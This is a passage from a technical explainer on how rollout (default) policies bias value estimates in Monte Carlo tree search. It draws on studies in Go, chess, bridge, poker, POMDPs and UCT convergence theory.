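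Balancing gave high weights to some ugly shapes that strong players almost never choose. Huang and colleagues could not explain most of these, but suggest that a few help rollouts settle correctly whether a group of stones will survive. The balanced policy was also much more consistent than the imitation policy at saving threatened stones by capturing opposing ones. A strong human may delay such a capture to play a subtle move elsewhere, but this only works if the player remembers to come back.

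On the 19×19 board, the balanced weights, which came from 9×9 games, won 33% of games against GnuGo, compared with 42% for imitation. Increasing one weight, the preference for playing next to the previous move, raised the win rate to 41%. Graf and Platzner (2016), in *Monte-Carlo simulation balancing revisited*, later improved the algorithm and gained more than 200 Elo points over apprenticeship learning on the 19×19 board, so the advantage of balancing is not limited to small boards.

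It is hard to tell whether a policy is balanced by looking at it. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller removed Fuego's rollout rules one at a time and counted blunders, moves that turn a won position into a lost one. A rollout with an even number of blunders still ends with the right winner, so policies with many such rollouts should make good default policies. But in 100 games per policy, they found no appreciable correlation between how many games had an even number of blunders and how strong the search was. Without the rule that defends stones threatened with capture, 85 games had an even number of blunders, compared with 72 for the full policy. Yet the search without this rule won only 18% of its games against the search with it.

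Fernando and Müller offer two reasons why the count failed. The games started from an empty board and reached positions unlike those at the edge of a search tree. Both sides also sometimes missed the same crucial move again and again, so whether the total was even was mostly chance.

The average number of points a policy loses per move, measured on about 57,000 positions from games between programs, was a better guide to search quality. Policies that lost fewer points tended to give better searches, particularly when the comparison started from random play and added one rule at a time. This is evidence against treating the paradox as a general law that skill is harmful. The relation was loose, though. Removing the defence rule increased the loss by only 0.3 points per move, compared with about 1 point for removing the pattern rules, yet it weakened the search more. This is likely because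 rollouts without the defence rule overrate almost every threat to capture.

The clearest evidence that a policy can play badly but work well in rollouts comes from a simple real-time strategy game, in which players gather resources, build units and fight. In *Are Strong Policies Also Good Playout Policies?*, Yang and Ontañón (2020) used policies with six weights, one for each type of action. They optimised some policies to win when played directly and others to win when a tree search used them for its rollouts. On one map, the policy optimised for rollouts lost every game it played directly, even against random play. When used for rollouts in the search, it beat the policy optimised for direct play 88% of the time.

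This policy gave two thirds of its weight to doing nothing and none to attacking. Rollouts in this program stop after 100 game cycles, when a fixed formula scores the position. Yang and Ontañón suggest that on a crowded map, where simulated fights end almost arbitrarily, standing still keeps the position the formula scores close to the one the search is evaluating. If so, the policy helped because it interfered little with the formula's evaluation, which is a different advantage from balance.

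In a follow-up, *Bandit-Based Policy Optimization for Monte Carlo Tree Search in RTS Games* (2020), Yang and Ontañón added a balanced policy, trained by Silver and Tesauro's method. In a tournament between searches, it won 29% of games, compared with 52% for the policy optimised for direct play and 62% for the one optimised for rollouts. They conclude that a good default policy needs more than balance. The balanced policy was difficult to train, though, because a single set of six weights had to cover three different maps and was learned from positions in games between random players.

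### Uneven skill with a single player

With a single agent and an exact simulator, only a perfect default policy is balanced, because there is no opponent whose mistakes could offset the agent's own. A stronger default policy can still lead the planner to worse choices, because its play may improve more after some options than after others.

Suppose option A leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and option B leads to a choice between 0.9 and 0. Random rollouts give A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.45, so the planner takes A, then compares the two rewards directly and collects 1. Now suppose that after training, the default policy takes the 0.9 after B but still chooses at random after A. Its rollouts give A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0.9, so the planner takes B and collects 0.9.

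If the default policy picks its first option at random, training raises its expected reward from 0.475 to 0.7 but lowers the planner's reward from 1 to 0.9. The improvement guarantee still holds, because the planner's 0.9 is more than the default policy's 0.7. A skilled policy can also hide differences between options if it recovers from bad first steps, as strong language models can when they complete partly written reasoning.

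James and colleagues describe the default policy as a kind of prior, the term in Bayesian statistics for what someone believes before seeing the evidence. The planner's actions beyond the edge of its search tree are uncertain, and the default policy supplies an assumption about them. Uniformly random play is the least committed assumption and a deterministic policy is the most committed. A confident prior takes a lot of evidence to overturn, so if it is wrong, the conclusions stay wrong for a long time. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, had similarly argued that random rollouts succeed in Go because they represent many possible futures, whereas deterministic play amounts to perfect confidence in one.

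The analogy with a prior is useful but has two limits. First, more rollouts from the same position do not correct a wrong default policy the way more data corrects a wrong prior. Growing the tree does, because explicit comparisons then replace the default policy. Second, random play is less neutral than "least committed" suggests. It favors no action, but it can strongly favor one result. If only one reply in ten is correct, for example, random play misses it 90% of the time.

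### Confident and wrong in a k-ary tree

James and colleagues tested the idea in artificial games with k actions at every position and h moves to the end. In the first experiment, k and h were both 5. The middle action was always the best, and the rewards for other choices were random. Each default policy picked an action by drawing a number from a normal distribution and rounding it. The mean determined which action the policy favoured, and the standard deviation determined how consistently. The researchers varied both from 0 to 4 and ran the search on 10,000 trees, with 30 simulations per move.

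The search found the best action most often when the policy strongly favoured that action. It did worst when the policy strongly favoured a wrong one, performing worse than with uniformly random rollouts. As the standard deviation grew, the results approached those of random play, whichever action the policy favoured.

With a standard deviation near zero, all rollouts from a given position end in the same place, so repeating them adds no information. The search also had little chance to correct the policy by growing its tree. Its 30 simulations could add at most 30 positions, just enough to fill the first two levels below the root (5 + 25). James and colleagues chose this low limit to imitate problems that are too large to search. With more simulations, the wrong policies should do less damage.

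James and colleagues acknowledge that these policies were wrong in the same way at every position, though they report a similar effect in more realistic problems. A policy written or trained for a task is more likely to be right in most positions and wrong in a few. The experiment shows that misplaced confidence can make a search worse than random, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens with ordinary policies.

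### When skilled rollouts help

In a second experiment, James and colleagues kept 5 actions but doubled the depth to 10 moves. They compared random rollouts with a policy that picks the best action 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The skilled policy led to better decisions at every number of simulations, up to 50,000 per move, and approached perfect play sooner.

Random play follows the best line from start to finish about once in 10 million rollouts, while the skilled policy does so about once in 165. In a large problem, as on the long chain of states, random rollouts may rank options correctly but be too noisy to use. The skilled policy was also equally skilled everywhere, so this test did not include the uneven improvement that misled the planner in the example with options A and B.

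The same trade-off explains why Go programs did not return to random rollouts. In Silver and Tesauro's table, search did better with every learned policy than with random play, including after 100,000 games of reinforcement learning. Erica won 7% of its games against Fuego with random rollouts and 69% with rollouts that imitated strong players. AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength, also used rollouts with pattern weights trained on human games, according to *Playout Policy Adaptation with Move Features* (2016).

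Strength alone is sufficient only when mistakes are very small compared with the differences that matter. Suppose a default policy loses at most e points per move on average, counting mistakes by both sides, and the rollout lasts T moves. The bias of an estimate cannot then exceed T·e, even if none of the mistakes cancel. Two options that truly differ by d are therefore in the right order, given enough rollouts, whenever

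2·T·e < d

With 50 moves left and options one point apart, this requires an average loss below 0.01 points per move. Fuego's full rollout policy lost about 4.5 points per move. A policy that far from perfect depends on its mistakes cancelling, or at least affecting both options equally, and making it stronger can disturb either condition. Longer rollouts make the requirement stricter, so the small-board results probably understate the problem in that respect. They may also overstate it, because Silver and Tesauro's search looked only one move ahead and left all later moves to the default policy.

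## Which situations look better or worse than they are?

When a default policy's mistakes do not cancel, the kind of mistake usually determines the direction of the bias. A policy that often misses the only good move undervalues positions where the agent must find such moves and overvalues positions where the opponent must find them. If the simulated player can see facts that the real player cannot, the simulations give no value to finding those facts out. If the other players follow one fixed policy once the lookahead ends, a planner may find strategies that beat that policy but would fail against players who adapt.

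### Positions that demand exact play

Suppose a difficult option gives a reward of 1 only if the agent then makes n correct moves in a row, and the default policy makes each of them with probability p. Rollouts value this option at pⁿ. For p = 0.9, that is 0.59 with five moves and 0.35 with ten, so a safe option that always gives 0.5 ranks first when the difficult option needs seven or more moves. But an agent that gets 99% of its moves right would do better with the difficult option, so for this agent the rollouts rank the wrong option first when the difficult option needs 7 to 68 moves.

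Many positions are more forgiving, because later moves can repair most of the damage from a mistake. If the default policy gets 10% of its moves wrong, and each mistake lowers the value by 0.02, ten-move rollouts undervalue the position by only about 0.02. A planner with such a default policy leans towards forgiving positions even though its objective doesn't penalize risk.

James and colleagues observed this preference in a full tree search when they ran experiments on searching curves. One of their curves is f(x) = |sin(1/x⁵)| for x between 0 and 1. It reaches its maximum of 1 many times on both sides of x = 1/2, so neither half is better. But the widest hump on the right is about 0.2 wide, while every hump on the left is narrower than 0.01. After 50,000 simulations, the search had mostly visited the smooth region on the right. A random point in the right half scores about 0.70 on average,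 compared with 0.64 in the left half. The preference does little harm on this curve because the smooth half also contains maxima.

It does harm on the curve described earlier, where the jagged left half has the higher peak but the search at first favoured the right:

g(x) = 1/2 + 1/2·|sin(1/x⁵)| for x < 1/2

g(x) = 7/20 + 1/2·|sin(1/x⁵)| for x ≥ 1/2

With purely random choices, the left half correctly ranks above the right, averaging 0.82 against about 0.70. But the smoother right half can overtake it as the tree grows. Halving the right half twice isolates its broadest hump, and the estimate then climbs towards that half's peak of 0.85. On the left, it takes about six halvings to isolate even the widest hump, and until then most rollouts still land on a mixture of peaks and troughs. An option can therefore look too bad because the search has not yet found the good choices within it, even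 if random play does fairly well there.

A default policy with some knowledge of the curve can add to the problem. In another test, James and colleagues used a default policy that looked one step ahead and chose each half with probability proportional to its value. This drew rollouts towards the region around the highest peak and made the other regions look worse than they were. They note that if the true maximum had been an isolated spike in one of those other regions, the search would have needed many simulations to correct the error.

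In backgammon, a player who has fallen behind can play a back game, which means holding points in the opponent's home area and waiting to hit an exposed piece late in the game. This takes careful timing. A program that plays back games badly loses too many rollouts from such positions and so undervalues them. It also tends to favour quieter openings, because bold opening moves expose pieces, and a player whose pieces get hit may have to play a back game.

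A common backgammon rollout plays 1,296 games, one for each combination of the first two dice rolls, but even that many games do not remove this bias. Modern opening theory is based mostly on computer rollouts, so a weakness that many programs share could influence which openings human players consider good.

### Traps that random opponents miss

The same weakness makes a position look too good when the opponent is the one who must find exact moves. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied this in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). They call a move a level-k trap if it lets the opponent force a win within the next k moves, counting both sides' moves. Minimax, the classic search method of chess programs, examines every move and reply to a fixed depth and assumes each side chooses its best option. A minimax search k + 1 moves deep always finds a level-k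 trap.

Random play rarely finds the winning moves in a trap. In a level-5 trap, the opponent needs three correct moves to win. If there are 30 legal moves each time and only one of them is correct, a random opponent finds all three in about one of every 27,000 rollouts. In the other rollouts, the opponent misses the win and the game continues, so the average is close to that of an ordinary position.

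Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined positions from 200 grandmaster games and found a shallow trap in about 12% of them after 47 moves, again counting both sides. In 200 games with partly random moves, the figure reached 15% at the same stage. Go has few such traps because the result usually depends on territory across the whole board, whereas an attack on one king can abruptly end a chess game. Smaller tactical errors still occur in Go, as in Fuego's rollouts without the defence rule.

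To test whether tree search detects the traps, Ramanujan and colleagues ran UCT on chess positions that contained one. On their scale, −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win for the player to move, so a correct estimate for a trap would be close to −1. Each row of the table is one position.

| Trap in the position | UCT's best move | Minimax's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
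| Level 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT greatly overrated every trap. It still gave the trap the lowest value in each row, so it would have avoided all four. But in the level-5 position, a move that loses by force came within 0.01 of UCT's highest-valued move, and early in the search it ranked above minimax's choice. Ramanujan and colleagues infer that UCT will often fall into what they call soft traps, which lose material or position without losing the game at once. These four positions don't test that directly, but *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) found soft traps throughout grandmaster chess, and UCT played chess worse than even a shallow minimax search.

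That comparison also suggests that the default policy is only part of the cause, because UCT did poorly even with a high-quality evaluation of positions. UCT also averages results on the way up the tree, so one winning reply among 30 has little weight until the search has visited it far more often than the others. When Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside a level-5 trap, its value stayed above −0.15 even after the search had examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed to prove the loss. The value of a level-3 trap soon dropped to −1.

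The bias also affects the player who could spring the trap. If that player's rollouts rarely contain the winning sequence, the position looks roughly even, and the planner may pass up a forced win.

### Information that seems to have no value

Often the agent cannot see everything that matters, such as the cards in other players' hands. It then has only a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s it might be in. Such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Under a good policy, the agent sometimes gives up immediate reward to find out which state it is in.

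Exact solutions are usually out of reach, so Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut called QMDP. It first works out the optimal values as if the agent could always see the state, and then averages them over the belief:

Q_MDP(b,a) = Σ_s b(s)·Q*(s,a)

The agent is still uncertain when it chooses a, but Q*(s,a) is the value for an agent that sees the state at every later step. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this as assuming that all partial observability disappears after a single step. QMDP values can be too high but never too low, because an agent that sees the state can do everything an agent that doesn't see it can do, and often more.

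For example, suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent can open a door, ask where the prize is, or wait. Opening a door ends the game, with a reward of 1 if the prize is there and 0 otherwise. Asking has a reward of −0.1. Waiting has a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9 (γ = 0.9). The table compares QMDP with rollouts in which the default policy opens a random door at the next step.

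| Action | QMDP | Random rollouts | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door now | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The best plan is to ask and then open the right door, which is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8. QMDP chooses to wait, because it assumes the agent will know the right door at the next step without asking. But waiting changes nothing, so the agent waits again at every step and never collects a reward. The planner with random rollouts opens a door at once and picks the right one half the time.

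Both methods rate asking exactly 0.1 below waiting, which is the penalty for asking. They give the answer no value because the simulated agent doesn't need it in QMDP and doesn't use it in the random rollouts. An estimate can include the value of information only if the simulated agent acts on what it learns and on nothing else. The improvement guarantee doesn't apply to QMDP, because the policy behind its values chooses doors using knowledge that the real agent lacks, so the real agent cannot follow it.

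In the two-door game, QMDP's estimate for asking is exactly right, and the agent goes wrong because QMDP overrates the alternative. This differs from the common explanation, also given in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), that QMDP undervalues actions that gain information. In a similar guessing problem in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025), the best achievable value is 0.5, but QMDP assigns a value of γ to an action that only delays the guess. A tighter approximation, which assumes that the agent learns each state one step late, also ranks this action above guessing.

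*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) states as a general result that planners built on the fully observed problem are suboptimal whenever an informative action gains more reward than it gives up, and that they fall short of the optimum by at least the difference. This is too strong for QMDP, which can gather information by accident. If waiting were impossible in the two-door game, QMDP would ask, because it would value asking at 0.8 and opening a door at 0.5. That choice would be correct, but QMDP would make it only because it overestimates the value of any delay.

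### Bridge with the cards face up

Bridge programs use the same kind of average. In bridge, one player, the declarer, tries to win a promised number of tricks without seeing the two opponents' cards. *GIB* (2011) describes a program of the same name that randomly deals the unseen cards in ways that fit the bidding and play so far, usually 50 times per decision. It solves each deal as if all four hands were face up, then plays the card with the best total result. This method is called perfect information Monte Carlo.

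Suppose the declarer needs to know which opponent holds a missing queen, and each is equally likely to have it. The declarer has four plans. Plan A succeeds if West has the queen, and plan B succeeds if East has it. Plan C postpones the guess. Plan D succeeds wherever the queen is.

| Plan | Estimated chance of success | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | 1/2 | 1/2 |
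| B: play East for the queen | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C: guess later | 1 | 1/2 |
| D: avoid the guess | 1 | 1 |

The program picks at random between C and D. The simulated declarer later plays West for the queen in deals where West has it, and East in deals where East has it. The average therefore credits plan C with both continuations, but the real declarer cannot tell these deals apart and has to choose one. This error is called strategy fusion.

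Perfect information Monte Carlo has a second problem, non-locality, which comes from what the opponents know. An opponent who can see the missing queen steers towards positions where the queen's location hurts the declarer. Reaching such a position is therefore evidence about the cards, and sampling deals without accounting for it produces the wrong mixture.

*Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) examined such algorithms using bridge as a test case. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) measured how well they performed on a large set of bridge problems. Averaging face-up deals solved 66% of the problems. The paper's own algorithm, payoff-reduction minimaxing, solved over 95% and exposed five errors in the expert text that supplied them.

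Textbook problems like these tend to reward the plays that the averaging method misses. GIB solved 100 of 180 problems from a commercial training program, while Bridge Baron, an established competitor, solved 33. Some of GIB's failures came from not gathering information, but most came from failing to combine several chances of success, as in plan D. At the 1998 world championships, it finished twelfth in a card-play contest against 34 of the world's best players. A planner with a systematic bias about information can therefore still play very well, at least in a game where many decisions don't depend on it and play reveals the cards.

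The simulated opponents also see all the cards, so concealing information from them seems to have no value either. Expert players sometimes avoid a bid that would tell the defenders too much, and they often choose plays that leave the defenders with a difficult guess. These choices gain nothing in a face-up simulation. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) presents a search that reduces strategy fusion by revealing the cards later, so that the player makes more of the simulated decisions without seeing them.

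### Opponents who never adapt

GIB chose its bids differently from its cards, and this led to another kind of error. For each possible bid, it used a database of about 3,000 bidding rules to simulate the rest of the auction for all four players, then scored the final contract on face-up deals. Suppose a gap in the database makes the simulated opponents respond foolishly whenever someone bids seven diamonds, which is a promise to win all 13 tricks. Few hands are good enough for that bid, so a program that simply follows the rules rarely encounters the gap. GIB, however, picks the bid with the best simulated result, so it will often bid seven diamonds against real opponents who don't make the same mistake.

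The rules can also be wrong about a partner. If the rules bid too cautiously, each partner assumes the other is holding back and bids more aggressively to compensate, so the pair bids too high.

A good choice, which leaves the opponent no answer, is hard to tell from a bad choice whose answer the simulated opponent misses. The more options a planner compares, the more likely it is to encounter a mistake in its model of the opponent. GIB's developers used such cases to find and repair gaps in the database, and also kept GIB close to the bids that the rules suggested.

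Better rules would help, but even a perfect opponent model can mislead a planner if the model never changes. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The first player chooses in secret before the second player chooses. The best strategy for both is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

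Now suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the second player follows this strategy. Each first move is then worth exactly zero:

Rock: 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0

Paper: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = 0

Scissors: −0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0

All three moves look equally good, so the planner might always play rock. An opponent who notices can switch to paper and win 1 point every time. Each value is correct against the fixed opponent, but equal values give the planner no reason to mix its moves.

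A small error in the model can also make the opponent look exploitable. If the planner assumes that the opponent picks each move a third of the time, rock appears to win 1/3 of a point per game. The planner then plays rock every time, and an opponent who adapts wins 1 point per game.

### Several continuations instead of one

Brown and colleagues address this problem by letting the opponent choose, where the lookahead ends, how to play the rest of the game. The planner stores several strategies for the opponent and estimates the outcome of each, and the opponent picks the one that is best for them. They must make the same choice in all situations they cannot tell apart, because otherwise they would be using information they do not have.

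In the game with double stakes for scissors, let the opponent's three continuations be always rock, always paper and always scissors. If the planner plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its expected results are

against rock: p − 2s

against paper: 2s − r

against scissors: 2r − 2p

To avoid losing on average against any of the three continuations, the planner needs p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p. These inequalities all hold only if r = p = 2s, so r and p are each 40% and s is 20%. A search that looks only one move ahead finds the best strategy when it uses three continuations instead of one.

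Brown and colleagues prove that the method finds an equilibrium strategy in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if the planner considers enough continuations and knows their exact values. A large game has far too many strategies to list, so in practice the planner has to rely on a few, which may not be enough.

They tested this with Modicum, a program that plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Before play, Modicum computes a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. In the second betting round, it searches to the end of the round and then allows the opponent four continuations: the blueprint itself and three versions that fold, call or raise more often. To favour folding, for example, it multiplies the probability of folding by ten and rescales all the probabilities. It uses rollouts to estimate the results under each continuation. For the first round,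 it uses ten continuations and stores their values in a table.

Brown and colleagues compared this with the same search using a single continuation, the blueprint. Both versions played against two earlier champion programs. The table shows average winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
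|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, the extra continuations turned a loss into a small win. The improvement against Slumbot was similar in size but within the margin of error. Even with one continuation, search did much better than no search against Baby Tartanian8, so assuming a fixed opponent reduced the benefit of planning but didn't eliminate it.

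Average winnings against two fixed programs are weak evidence of how a strategy would do against an opponent who studies its weaknesses. To test that, Brown and colleagues used a shorter poker game, small enough for them to calculate the best possible counter-strategy. The planner had to respond to a bet size missing from its blueprint. With one continuation, its response was easier to exploit than if it had treated the bet as a familiar size. With more continuations, search became clearly better, and with 16 its response was almost as hard to exploit as a strategy that had included this bet from the start.

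Giving the opponent more choices can also bias value estimates in the other direction. Some of the opponent's continuations may exploit flaws in the blueprint. If the planner assumes that it will follow the blueprint after the lookahead while the opponent picks the best reply, its position looks too bad and it plays too cautiously. Brown and colleagues suggest lowering the values of continuations that do better against the blueprint than the opponent's own blueprint strategy does.

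Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, instead lets every player, including the one that is searching, choose among four continuations at a leaf: the blueprint and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). An unbalanced strategy then gets a low value in the search because the other players can switch to a continuation that exploits it.

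In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five opponents at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 elite professionals. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 25), which is a high win rate at this level. Brown and Sandholm didn't compare this with a version of Pluribus that used only one continuation, so the direct evidence that using several helps comes from the two-player games. The proof also applies only to two players. With more players, strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together, so even a correct list of continuations would not guarantee safe play.

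## Do deeper search and learned value functions remove the bias?

A default policy biases an estimate only through the actions it picks. A planner can therefore reduce the bias by growing its search tree, which leaves fewer actions to the default policy, or by using a better policy beyond the tree.

### How UCT converges on the optimal value

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006) and argued that its estimates converge to the optimal value. At a position one move from the end, with all its moves already in the tree, UCT keeps trying the worse moves, but in the long run they get only about ln n of the n visits. The position's average result therefore differs from the best move's value by order (ln n)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. One level up, the search compares positions whose averages are approaching their optimal values, so the same argument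 applies at each level up to the root. Early rollouts stay in the averages, but their weight shrinks as visits accumulate.

In the three-cards game, the tree has only 14 positions below the start, so the search soon adds them all and the default policy has no moves left to choose. In Go, two moves with 200 options each lead to 40,000 positions, and a search of 10,000 iterations can add at most a quarter of them to the tree. The default policy still chooses almost every move beyond the few lines that the search explores deeply.

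Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on P-games, artificial two-player games in which every move has a hidden value and their sum decides the winner. They generated 200 game trees and ran each search method 200 times on every tree. When every simulated action was random, the share of wrong decisions levelled off well above zero, because more rollouts could not correct errors in how the moves were ranked. UCT's share fell to zero, and the number of simulations it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of possible games.

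Their proof has a gap, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The proof assumes that averages inside the tree settle exponentially fast, which is unlikely because the choices below each position keep changing. Shah and colleagues replaced √(ln n) in UCT's exploration term with n^(1/4) and proved convergence for problems without random transitions. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), a 2025 analysis extends this result to random transitions.

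### How long convergence can take

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a simple problem that UCT takes extremely long to solve. At each of D steps, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and the reward for stopping falls by 1/D at each later step. Continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. Until the search reaches the end, continuing has led only to lower rewards than stopping at the first step, so UCT uses nearly all its simulations on stopping there.

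The original proof contained an error, which Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*. With the n^(1/4) exploration term, the number of simulations before the search first reaches the reward of 1 is at least

2^(2^⌊D − 2 − 4·log₂ D⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For D = 32, this is 2^1024, or more than 10^308. A program that tried every path through a binary tree of that depth would need only about 4 billion simulations. UCT's usual logarithmic term is even slower for large D. Orseau and Munos also derive a bound for the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. If the network gives both actions equal weight and the exploration constant is 4, their formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, about 10^77, at a depth of 20.

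These bounds are consistent with Shah and colleagues' convergence proof, because the constants in that proof depend on the depth of the tree. The example is stronger evidence of slow convergence than of bad decisions, since with D = 32 an agent that stops at once still gets 31/32 of the maximum. Coquelin and Munos propose a safer version of UCT that explores much more near the root, but it samples both actions almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one is obviously bad.

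More search can make decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studies artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. In the harshest version, any wrong move in a won position loses the game. Deep in such a tree, wins are about as common below a good move as below a bad one, so averaging over many deep positions hides which move is better.

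Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT can then get worse with more search even if it evaluates every position perfectly. But their proof requires an exploration constant of at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a search of N positions. For N = 1,000, that is about 8,500, whereas typical values are around 1. They also found the same effect in experiments on a range of these games, which are more relevant to practice than the proof. Chess has some of the same structure. In 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning.

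### What lookahead does to errors at the leaves

Most planners stop long before the end of the game and rely on a value estimate at each leaf. Suppose each estimate is within ε of the optimal value V*. If the estimates come from rollouts, ε must be large enough to cover the policy gap.

An agent that looks one step ahead adds the immediate reward to γ times the estimate for the next state, so it can lose up to 2γε at every step, with later losses discounted:

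V*(s) − V^agent(s) ≤ 2γε·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ)

This is a standard bound, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning for continuous control, uses in its analysis.

Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a search of H steps as a one-step choice with better estimates. The first H − 1 levels above the leaves each take the best action exactly, and each level multiplies the largest possible error by γ. The bound then becomes

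2γ^H·ε/(1 − γ)

For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible value is 10. If leaf errors are at most ε = 0.5 and each state has three actions, the bound and the size of a full search are as follows.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible loss | Leaves in a full tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 243 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 3.5 billion |

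With one step of lookahead, the bound is nearly useless because it allows a loss of 90% of the maximum value. Twenty steps reduce that to 12% but require searching billions of leaves. These are worst cases, and the real loss is usually smaller. For instance, if all the leaves are at the same depth and their values are off by the same amount, the errors cancel and the agent loses nothing.

The bound shrinks only because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, halving it takes 69 steps of lookahead. With γ = 1, as in board games, the factor γ^H stays at 1, so depth alone guarantees no improvement until the search reaches the end of the game. Deeper search still usually helps in these games, partly because positions closer to the end tend to be easier to judge.

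More simulations do not help with this part of the error. Shah and colleagues show that a search of fixed depth H with n simulations estimates V* with a bias of at most

γ^H·ε + O(1/√n)

The second term shrinks as the search runs longer, but the first shrinks only if the tree gets deeper or the leaf estimates improve.

### From rollouts to value networks

Better leaf estimates were central to AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Its value network is a neural network that predicts the winner directly from a position. At each leaf, AlphaGo combined this prediction v with the result z of one fast rollout:

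V(leaf) = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

The best setting was λ = 1/2, where AlphaGo used both the value network and rollouts and had an Elo rating of 2890. It rated higher with rollouts alone (2416) than with the value network alone (2177), though even the value network alone rated higher than any other Go program in the test. Silver and colleagues explain that the two complement each other because the value network approximates the results of a strong policy that is too slow for rollouts, while the rollouts give exact results for a weaker policy.

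One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the strong policy and took about 15,000 times less computation. But the network first had to be trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no rollouts (DeepMind, 2017). It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This shows that a program can reach superhuman strength without rollouts. It doesn't show that removing them made the program stronger, because AlphaGo Zero also had a different network and learned without human games.

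### Whose value does the network predict?

A value network doesn't need a default policy to play moves during the search, but its predictions still depend on a policy. AlphaGo's value network learned from games in which a policy network played both sides. If the value network had learned perfectly, it would have output V^π for that policy network, including the effects of the policy's mistakes.

Silver and colleagues trained two policy networks, one that imitated human players and a stronger one that had improved by playing against itself. Values learned from the stronger network's games worked better in the search, but the human-like network was better for suggesting moves to explore, probably because it proposed a wider variety of good moves.

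In AlphaGo Zero's training games, the search chose the moves, with some randomness for variety. Its value network therefore approximates how well the searching program played during training. That program is a much stronger default policy than fast rollouts, but it does not play perfectly. If it later searches longer than it did in training, it may play better than its value network predicts.

Learned values also lose the improvement guarantee. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the guarantee does not extend to arbitrary value functions. A trained network falls between an exact policy value and an arbitrary function, since it approximates a policy's value with errors that vary by position.

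### Improving the policy repeatedly

Policy iteration can shrink the remaining policy gap. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes AlphaZero's training as a form of policy iteration that uses self-play. The search plays better than the network alone. The network then learns to predict the search's moves and the game results, and the next search uses the improved network.

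Search still made AlphaGo Zero much stronger at the end of training. The full program had an Elo rating of 5185, compared with 3055 for its network choosing moves without search. Training can also fail to correct the network's mistakes. If the network scores a strong move very low and the search rarely tries it, the training games contain little evidence that the move is good.

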